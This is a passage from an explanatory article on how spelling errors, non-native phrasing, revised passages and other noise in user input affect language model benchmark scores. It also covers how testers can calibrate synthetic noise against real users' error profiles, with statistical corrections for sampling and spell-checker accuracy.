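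The 15-point loss is probably also too high for most non-native speakers. Liu and colleagues chose the lowest level of English on the European scale (A, for basic users), partly to make the loss as large as possible. Someone at that level would rarely write a university exam question in English. The rewriting is supposed to preserve the meaning, but if it replaced a technical term with a vaguer one, part of the loss came from missing information.

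Other tests found smaller effects from grammar and phrasing. In a York University thesis, Lacalamita (2026) found that grammatical rewrites of prompts barely changed the output of three models, though the thesis measured shifts in film recommendations and in a test of privacy bias rather than accuracy. Schmidtová and colleagues also found little connection between simplified phrasing and translation quality.

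### Passages that people have revised

When users ask about a document, its text may differ from benchmark text in more than spelling. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro studied this in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025, later published in Findings of ACL 2026) by replacing the passages in reading tests with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history. They left the questions unchanged and kept only those whose answers still appeared in the new passage.

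People made all of these edits, and each remains in its original context, unlike errors a program copies from a typo list. But many of the edits corrected or expanded the text, so they aren't errors. The study also changes only the passage, so it does not measure how models handle the messages users type.

In the 2025 version, 16 older models lost at most 1.5% of their overall score on two widely used reading tests. Whether a model failed depended on where the edit was. The sentence with the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the answerable questions that at least one model got wrong only after the edit, compared with 71.5% of those that every model got right both times. The number of bytes changed had almost no correlation with failure, so a perturbation rate would have been a poor guide to the loss in this study.

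The 2025 version also reported a far larger loss, averaging 22.24% for 13 newer models on DROP, a test that often requires counting or arithmetic. The published version reports a single-digit loss, so the earlier figure is not a reliable estimate of the loss from natural variation. The early results already suggested that the sample was small. Several models' losses were close to simple fractions, such as 20% (1/5), 18.18% (2/11) and 22.22% (2/9), as expected if each model had only a few correct answers to lose.

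Wu (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, tested whether models do worse on passages that differ from the ones they saw in training. Wu grouped revised Wikipedia passages by how close in meaning they were to the version in each model's training data. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy fell by more than 30% from the most similar group to the least similar one. The revisions had little or no effect on people's answers.

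This suggests that a benchmark with familiar passages can overstate how well a model would do on a user's own document, even if neither contains a typo. But the study only covered models with public training data, and some of those models lag behind the best commercial ones.

### Punctuation, spacing, missing words and shorthand

Users often leave out punctuation, but tests more often add it. In *ArithmAttack*, Abedin, Qamar and colleagues (2025) inserted extra punctuation marks into maths problems and found that more marks led to lower scores. Their result is weak evidence about the effect of leaving out a question mark. Most missing marks are probably harmless to a language model, but a missing comma or full stop can change which words belong together.

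Missing spaces are also common in natural errors, but a generator limited to letters never produces them. Eisenberg and colleagues found that missing spaces did less damage than typos within words. With errors in 25% of words, merged words lowered performance by 2.6 dB in the attribute task with one microphone, compared with 4.1 dB for wrong neighbouring keys. Adding spacing errors to a test could therefore lower the average harm per error.

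Missing words can lower scores much more. When Joshi and colleagues deleted words, the score fell by more than 5% in 16 of 24 combinations, and by more than half in four of those. But they removed 10% to 50% of the words and aimed to remove only content words. Someone typing in a hurry is more likely to drop an occasional "the" or "to", which a model can easily fill in.

Abbreviations may cause more trouble because they can have several meanings. A nurse might write "pt c/o SOB x3d" for a patient who has complained of shortness of breath for three days. Joshi and colleagues left abbreviations for future work, so their results don't show how well the models handle clinical shorthand.

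Some of these losses may be avoidable. In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered school maths problems to imitate real users' untidy input. The noise hurt open models such as Llama and Qwen more than closed ones. Telling a model to tidy up the problem before solving it improved results by 2% to 12%, and training it to do so with reinforcement learning improved them by 3% to 25%. The same step could restore punctuation or expand a familiar abbreviation, but it would not correct "50 mg" to "500 mg" if both doses are plausible.

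### Which omissions change scores

Experiments have shown that non-native phrasing, missing content words and revised passages can all lower scores, and that the position of an error can matter more than the number of errors. The size of these effects in chat is uncertain because programs generated the non-native phrasing and the deletions, the revisions were to documents, and the best evidence on position comes from a small audio model.

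People's real-word errors may plausibly do more harm than non-words, and mistyped quantities, missing punctuation and clinical shorthand may cause losses that typo tests miss, but neither has been shown. To test real-word errors, researchers could collect messages in which users typed the wrong word and compare the model's answers to three versions of each: the original, a corrected version, and one with an ordinary typo in the same word.

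## How to set the noise for a given group of users

To choose noise that represents a particular group of users, a tester first has to measure how that group writes. This process, calibration, takes seven steps:

1. Define the population, including its language, its device and the kind of message. An example is nurses who type English questions to an assistant on a hospital computer.
2. Pick users at random and take a few messages from each.
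3. Have people correct some of the messages, changing as little as possible.
4. Align each original with its corrected version and label every difference with a kind of error.
5. Turn the counts into an error profile, which gives the frequency of each kind of error and the spread of error rates across messages and users.
6. Use the profile to insert errors into clean test questions.
7. Check that the noisy questions have the same profile as the messages, and that they cause the same loss as users' own errors.

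The group should be narrowly defined, because even people who use the same kind of device can differ a lot. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) describes a typing simulator with settings that match the speed, error rate and backspacing of a target group. For Finnish typists, its finished sentences had omissions at a rate of 0.07% and substitutions at 0.11%, close to the typists' own accuracy. In Palin and colleagues' study, volunteers typing on phones left 2.34% of characters wrong, about 13 times the simulator's combined rate of 0.18% if both rates count characters.

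### Sampling users rather than messages

Many messages from a few people give false precision, because messages by the same person tend to have similar error rates. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information such a sample contains:

effective number of messages = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of messages, m is the number from each user, and ρ is the correlation between the error rates of two messages by the same user. If ρ is 0.3, 1,000 messages from 20 users (50 each) provide as much information as 64 independent messages, while 1,000 messages from 500 users (two each) provide as much as 769. A tester who treats the first sample as 1,000 independent messages gets a confidence interval about four times too narrow.

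One remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole users. The tester draws users at random with replacement, keeps all of each user's messages, recalculates the error rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method to estimate how often reviewers' remarks on scientific papers are similar. It resamples whole papers instead of individual pairs of remarks, drawing from 82 papers 10,000 times.

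Resampling can't add users that the sample missed. If one user in ten is very careless, a random sample of 20 users has a 12% chance of including none of them (0.9^20).

### From corrected essays to noise

Náplava and colleagues, who collected token edit rates from corrected essays and web discussions, also wrote KaziText, a program that uses such texts to generate noise. It reads a list of the corrections in each sentence and estimates how often writers make each of eight kinds of error.

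| Kind of error | What KaziText does to clean text |
|---|---|
| Diacritics | Strips them from single characters or a whole sentence |
| Capitals | Changes the case of the first letter or of other letters |
| Spelling | Inserts, drops, replaces or swaps letters ("worng"), or puts in a similar valid word ("brake" for "break") |
| Prefixes and suffixes | Replaces common ones ("doing" for "do") |
| Punctuation | Inserts, drops or replaces marks |
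| Spacing | Inserts or drops spaces |
| Word order | Reorders neighbouring words |
| Other common changes | Replaces, adds or drops phrases as the writers did ("a" for "the") |

The estimates for one group of writers form that group's profile. Czech alone has four profiles. None of the eight kinds relies on rules for a particular language, so the program can produce a profile for any language with a corrected corpus.

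KaziText also measures the distribution of error rates across sentences. It then draws a new error rate from that distribution for each clean sentence, so some sentences stay clean and others get many errors. To make the noise heavier or lighter, KaziText scales the probabilities of all the errors.

Náplava and colleagues took the training and test profiles from separate parts of each corpus, so a model trained on the noise was not tested on noise built from the same counts. They also repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

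One experiment suggests that matching the amount of noise to the group helps. Náplava and colleagues trained a program for grammatical analysis on different amounts of noise, then tested it on text with the amount they had measured for each of the four Czech groups. The program did best when the training noise was close to the measured amount. But KaziText generated both the training and the test noise, so the result doesn't show that the noise resembles the errors these groups make.

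KaziText draws a new error rate for each sentence independently, but a careless typist is likely to be careless throughout a conversation. To imitate chat users more realistically, a tester should first draw a rate for each simulated user and then let it vary from message to message.

As a second change, the tester can draw error rates directly from the list of rates observed in real messages. KaziText records the spread of error rates as a standard deviation, which describes the spread poorly if most messages have no errors and a few have many.

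The profile should also record how many errors each wrong word contains, because a token edit rate counts a word with three wrong letters the same as a word with one. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026), making three edits in each of 20% of words did about twice as much damage as making one edit in each of 50%, although the total number of edits was similar.

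Which wrong letter replaces the right one seems to matter less. When Hu and colleagues replaced letters in the same share of words, five small open models lost an average of 3.1 points with neighbouring keys and 3.6 with random letters. A keyboard map is therefore a useful refinement, but a tester with little time should measure the error rates first.

### When chat messages replace essays

Essay annotators correct everything that breaks the rules of written English. Applying that standard to chat would count many deliberate choices as errors, so the annotators of *ErAConD* made exceptions for internet shorthand, slang, and short answers that are not full sentences. They corrected 1,735 messages that people with at least intermediate English had typed to a chatbot about films or the COVID-19 pandemic.

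Even with these exceptions, the rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. The annotators made about 9.5 corrections per 100 tokens, but only 2.8 of these fixed serious errors in grammar or word choice. The profile should keep dropped capitals, missing punctuation and shorthand separate so that a tester can switch each one on or off.

Leaving these kinds out because they seem harmless would be a mistake. Removing capitals and punctuation lowered Hu and colleagues' scores by 2.7% of their clean level, almost as much as swapping adjacent letters in some of the words (2.8%).

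The rate also depends on the annotator. When two ErAConD annotators corrected the same conversations, one made 116 corrections and the other 168, and only 59 matched. Yet each accepted about 96% of the other's sentences without changes, so both sets of corrections were reasonable. A profile from the second annotator would still contain 45% more errors than one from the first. Averaging profiles from at least two annotators reduces the influence of one person's habits, and the difference between the profiles shows how uncertain the rate is.

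Automatic correctors trained on essays are a poor substitute for human annotators. ErAConD tested a leading one on its conversations. Only 14% of the corrector's changes matched the annotators' corrections, and it found 33% of the errors. Some of the unmatched changes may have been valid, because ErAConD focused mainly on serious errors and may not have counted corrections to punctuation. After the corrector was trained further on chat, 68% of its changes matched, but it found only 12% of the errors.

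Testers also have to leave pasted text out of the profile. For phone users, they can use a simulator, such as the one fitted to Finnish typists, instead of inserting errors by rule. It types a phrase, makes slips and corrects some of them, so the output contains only the uncorrected errors. The simulator starts from the correctly spelled phrase, so testers would need a separate source for misspellings.

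### Correcting a spell checker's count

A spell checker can process far more messages than people can correct, but it misses some errors and flags some correct words. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong words it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct words it leaves alone. The share of words it flags is therefore

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

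Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade answers, and it works the same way for a spell checker.

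Suppose a checker flags 12% of words, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true error rate is then (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. At that rate, about 93 of every 1,000 words are wrong. The checker flags about 75 of those and about 45 of the 907 correct words, for a total of 120, or 12%.

The estimate depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity, because most words are correct. If the specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the estimate would fall from 9.3% to 6.8%. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 would raise the estimate only to 10.8%.

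People therefore need to check many correct words, not just the errors. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty that comes from measuring the checker on a limited sample. With 200 wrong and 200 correct words, the 95% confidence interval in this example is about ±3.7 percentage points, even if the checker has processed millions of messages. With 200 wrong and 2,000 correct words, the interval shrinks to about ±1.3 points. These figures treat the words as independent, so the true intervals are wider if a few users wrote many of them.

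The correction is least reliable when errors are rare. At the Yahoo Answers rate of 0.7% spelling errors, this checker would flag 5.5% of words, and nine out of ten flags would be false. Misjudging its specificity by one percentage point would shift the estimated error rate by 1.3 points, almost twice the 0.7% rate.

If the flagged rate falls below the false alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. A checker with 95% specificity that flags 4% of words would give an estimated true rate of −1.3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero, but errors may still be present. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects, and no formula could recover them from a count of zero.

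That paper also warns against mixing units. Its sensitivity was a share of defect patterns and its flagged rate a share of conversation turns, so the corrected figure was only a rough illustration. A tester would make the same mistake by measuring the share of misspelled messages a checker catches and applying it to a count of words.

Reusing a checker's sensitivity and specificity for another group is also risky. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of errors differs between the two samples, provided the sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 on one model's answers to biology questions but 1.09 on another's, where a sum of 1 is no better than chance. In one case, Fiedler found that using the same figures for both models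 led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

The same could happen with typos. Suppose a checker flags 12% of words in messages from both nurses and retail customers. If its specificity is 0.95 for the customers but 0.92 for the nurses, because their messages contain more drug names, the true typo rates are 9.3% for the customers and 5.6% for the nurses. Anyone who used the customers' specificity for both groups would wrongly estimate the nurses' rate at 9.3% too.

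### Why one average rate can mislead

Running the test at the average of the users' error rates can cause problems, as the following invented population shows. For simplicity, all messages have the same length.

| Share of messages | Words with an error | Loss in points | Contribution to the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 5% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 20% | 8 | 0.8 |

The average error rate is 3%, and the average loss across the population is 1.0 point. Assume that loss changes linearly between the three error rates in the table. A test with errors in 3% of words then gives a loss of 0.6 points, because 3% is three fifths of the way from 0% to 5%. This understates the average loss. A standard test at 10% gives 3.3 points, more than triple the average. Neither test shows that a tenth of messages lose 8 points.

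The average rate understates the loss here because the curve gets steeper as noise increases. If the curve were a straight line, with a loss of 0.4 points for every percentage point of noise, the average loss across the population would be 1.2 points, the same as in a test at 3% noise. Náplava and colleagues found roughly straight lines up to a token edit rate of 30%. When the line is straight, the average rate is enough to estimate the average loss, although it still doesn't show the 8-point loss among the worst-affected messages.

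Newer evidence suggests that the relationship between error rate and accuracy can be nonlinear. Hu and colleagues varied the share of words with a typing error for two of their open models on three benchmarks. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words had an error, then fell. When every word had an error, the models lost 30 to 40 points on school maths problems.

With a curve like that, the tests at 3% and 10% could both miss the problem. Suppose there is no loss up to 12% but a loss of 8 points at 20%. The population then loses 0.8 points on average, all of it in the worst tenth of messages.

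A better method is to run the test at several rates and weight each loss by the share of messages with that rate:

population loss = sum of (share of messages × loss at their error rate)

The tester can also draw a rate for each test question from the observed distribution, which estimates the same average in a single run. In either case, the tester should also report the loss for the most error-prone users, since a model can do well on average and still often fail them.

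### Error frequencies in conversational tests

A test that uses conversations can also include misunderstandings, and their frequency needs calibrating too. Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig (2024), in *CoPrUS*, based this frequency partly on observed dialogues. They started with MultiWOZ, a collection of written dialogues in which one person plays a customer and another plays a booking system. They considered these dialogues unrealistically smooth, so they had a language model add three kinds of miscommunication and the system's attempts to resolve them.

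Steindl and colleagues based the frequency of miscommunications on a study of spoken dialogue systems, in which 28% to 32% of conversations contained a communication error, or 19% when errors caused by speech recognition were excluded. They chose to put one miscommunication in 18% of dialogues, reasoning that simple bookings cause fewer misunderstandings but that their own definition of an error was broader.

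They had no data on the mix of errors, so they assumed that 60% would be cases in which the user immediately realises that they have not understood the system, 20% would be misunderstandings that the user notices only later, and 20% would be loosely related questions. They list this split as a limitation. A tester without such data can repeat the test with other plausible splits and see whether the conclusion changes.

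Steindl and colleagues found that several models trained on the altered dialogues did about as well as models trained on the originals, but they did not measure how much miscommunication hurts a system or test whether the models recovered from errors. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a more recent test of agents under noisy conditions, leaves evaluation with real users to future work.

Matching the frequency of errors may not be enough in a conversation, because each user message depends on the assistant's previous answer. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) distinguish between whether a simulator writes like people and whether an agent succeeds and fails with it in the same cases as with people. They call the second property outcome calibration. Using 483 conversations between people and a customer-service agent, they found that simulators often ranked differently on the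 two properties.

Their results also show how a check can be circular. One simulator scored by far the best on a measure of natural behaviour, but its developers had optimised it with the same list of features the measure uses. Calibrated noise has the same problem, because it should match the error frequencies that went into it, and a match mostly shows that the program works. A stronger check compares the noise with messages from users outside the original sample, for example with the distance measure from *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*.

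Even then, the comparison is between texts, not the losses they cause. Zhou and colleagues compared people with simulators and concluded that an agent's success with a simulator shows only that it can handle that simulator, and that claims about real users need a separate test with people.

### Comparing real messages with their corrected versions

The decisive check uses three versions of each message: the original, a version in which people have corrected the errors, and the corrected version with calibrated noise. The same model answers all three, which gives two losses:

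real loss = score on corrected messages − score on originals

simulated loss = score on corrected messages − score on corrected messages with noise

Suppose the model scores 80 on the corrected messages, 77 on the originals and 78 with calibrated noise. The noise then reproduces two points of the three-point drop caused by users' errors. The tester should look for what the profile leaves out, for example by adding missing kinds of error one at a time, rather than raise the rate until the losses match. Resampling users shows whether the one-point gap could be due to chance.

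The gap between real and synthetic input can be far larger than one point. For *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (2020), researchers collected 240 spoken requests from real people and ran them through a speech recogniser. A model that scored 93.4 on clean text scored 87.0 on average with synthetic perturbations and 65.2 on the real requests. The researchers explain that a real request can contain several problems at once, while each synthetic test added only one. But people phrased the requests in their own words, and there were no corrected versions to compare them with, so unfamiliar wording may account for part of the 28-point loss.

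Náplava and colleagues' Czech sentences from Reverso and the 60 search queries in DL-Typo have corrected versions. No published study appears to have made corrected versions of chat messages by changing only the errors.

Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (*Conversational User-AI Intervention*, 2025) came closest. They took WildChat conversations in which the user seemed dissatisfied, had a language model rewrite the message that preceded the unsatisfactory answer, and generated a new answer. When GPT-4o both rewrote the message and answered it, a judge preferred the new answer in 80% of cases.

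The rewrites also made requests clearer and more specific, sometimes by guessing what the user wanted, so this doesn't measure the harm from typos. One original message was just "Ruleta Casino". The original answers also seem to have come from the chat log rather than from the model that answered the rewrites. When Llama 3 8B both rewrote and answered the messages, the new version won only 36% of comparisons. When GPT-4o answered Llama's rewrites instead, the new version won 59%. A fair test would have the same model answer both versions.

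Correctors can cause a similar problem by changing a message's meaning. For example, a corrector usually can't tell that "50 mg" should have been "500 mg". If the corrector guesses the right dose from other evidence, the corrected message contains information the model never received, which makes the loss look larger. Discarding all such messages makes the loss look smaller, because it removes some of the most harmful errors. A second annotator can mark the unclear cases, and the tester can report the loss with and without them.

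Automatic correction would avoid the manual work but could badly understate the loss. On the Reverso sentences, a correction program raised the translation score by only 0.8 BLEU points, compared with 7.6 for manual correction. Current language models probably correct far more of the errors, but people would still need to check that the models changed nothing else.

Most chat requests have no answer key, so another model often has to judge the answers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested how a prompt's fluency affects the answer. They had a language model translate real Chinese chat prompts into English at different levels of fluency, then gave the judge a clean translation to show what the user wanted. A typo test could likewise give the judge the corrected message with each answer, without revealing which version the model received.

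The judge in that study was only moderately reliable, with a correlation of 0.55 between its scores and the average scores of two people. The effects were also small. When a prompt scored one point higher on one of the fluency measures, which run from 1 to 4, the answer's quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. If typos lower quality by 0.1 points and the difference between the two grades for each message has a standard deviation of 1, a tester would need about 1,500 messages from different users to measure the loss to within 0.05 points. Even a large sample will give a biased result if the judge is less accurate on answers to noisy messages than to clean ones.

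Answers can also vary by chance, and this variation needs to be measured. When Hu and colleagues ran the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong, even though they had set the models to always pick the most likely next token. Running the corrected messages twice shows how many answers change without any typos.

Privacy may be the hardest practical problem, because the most useful messages are often the most personal. Replacing names before annotators see the messages protects users, but it also removes misspelled names, which may be among the most harmful errors. One solution is to misspell the replacement in a similar way, for example by replacing "Jonh" with "Brain", a misspelling of "Brian". A company could also run the check internally and publish only the error profile and the two losses, leaving out rare misspellings that might identify someone.
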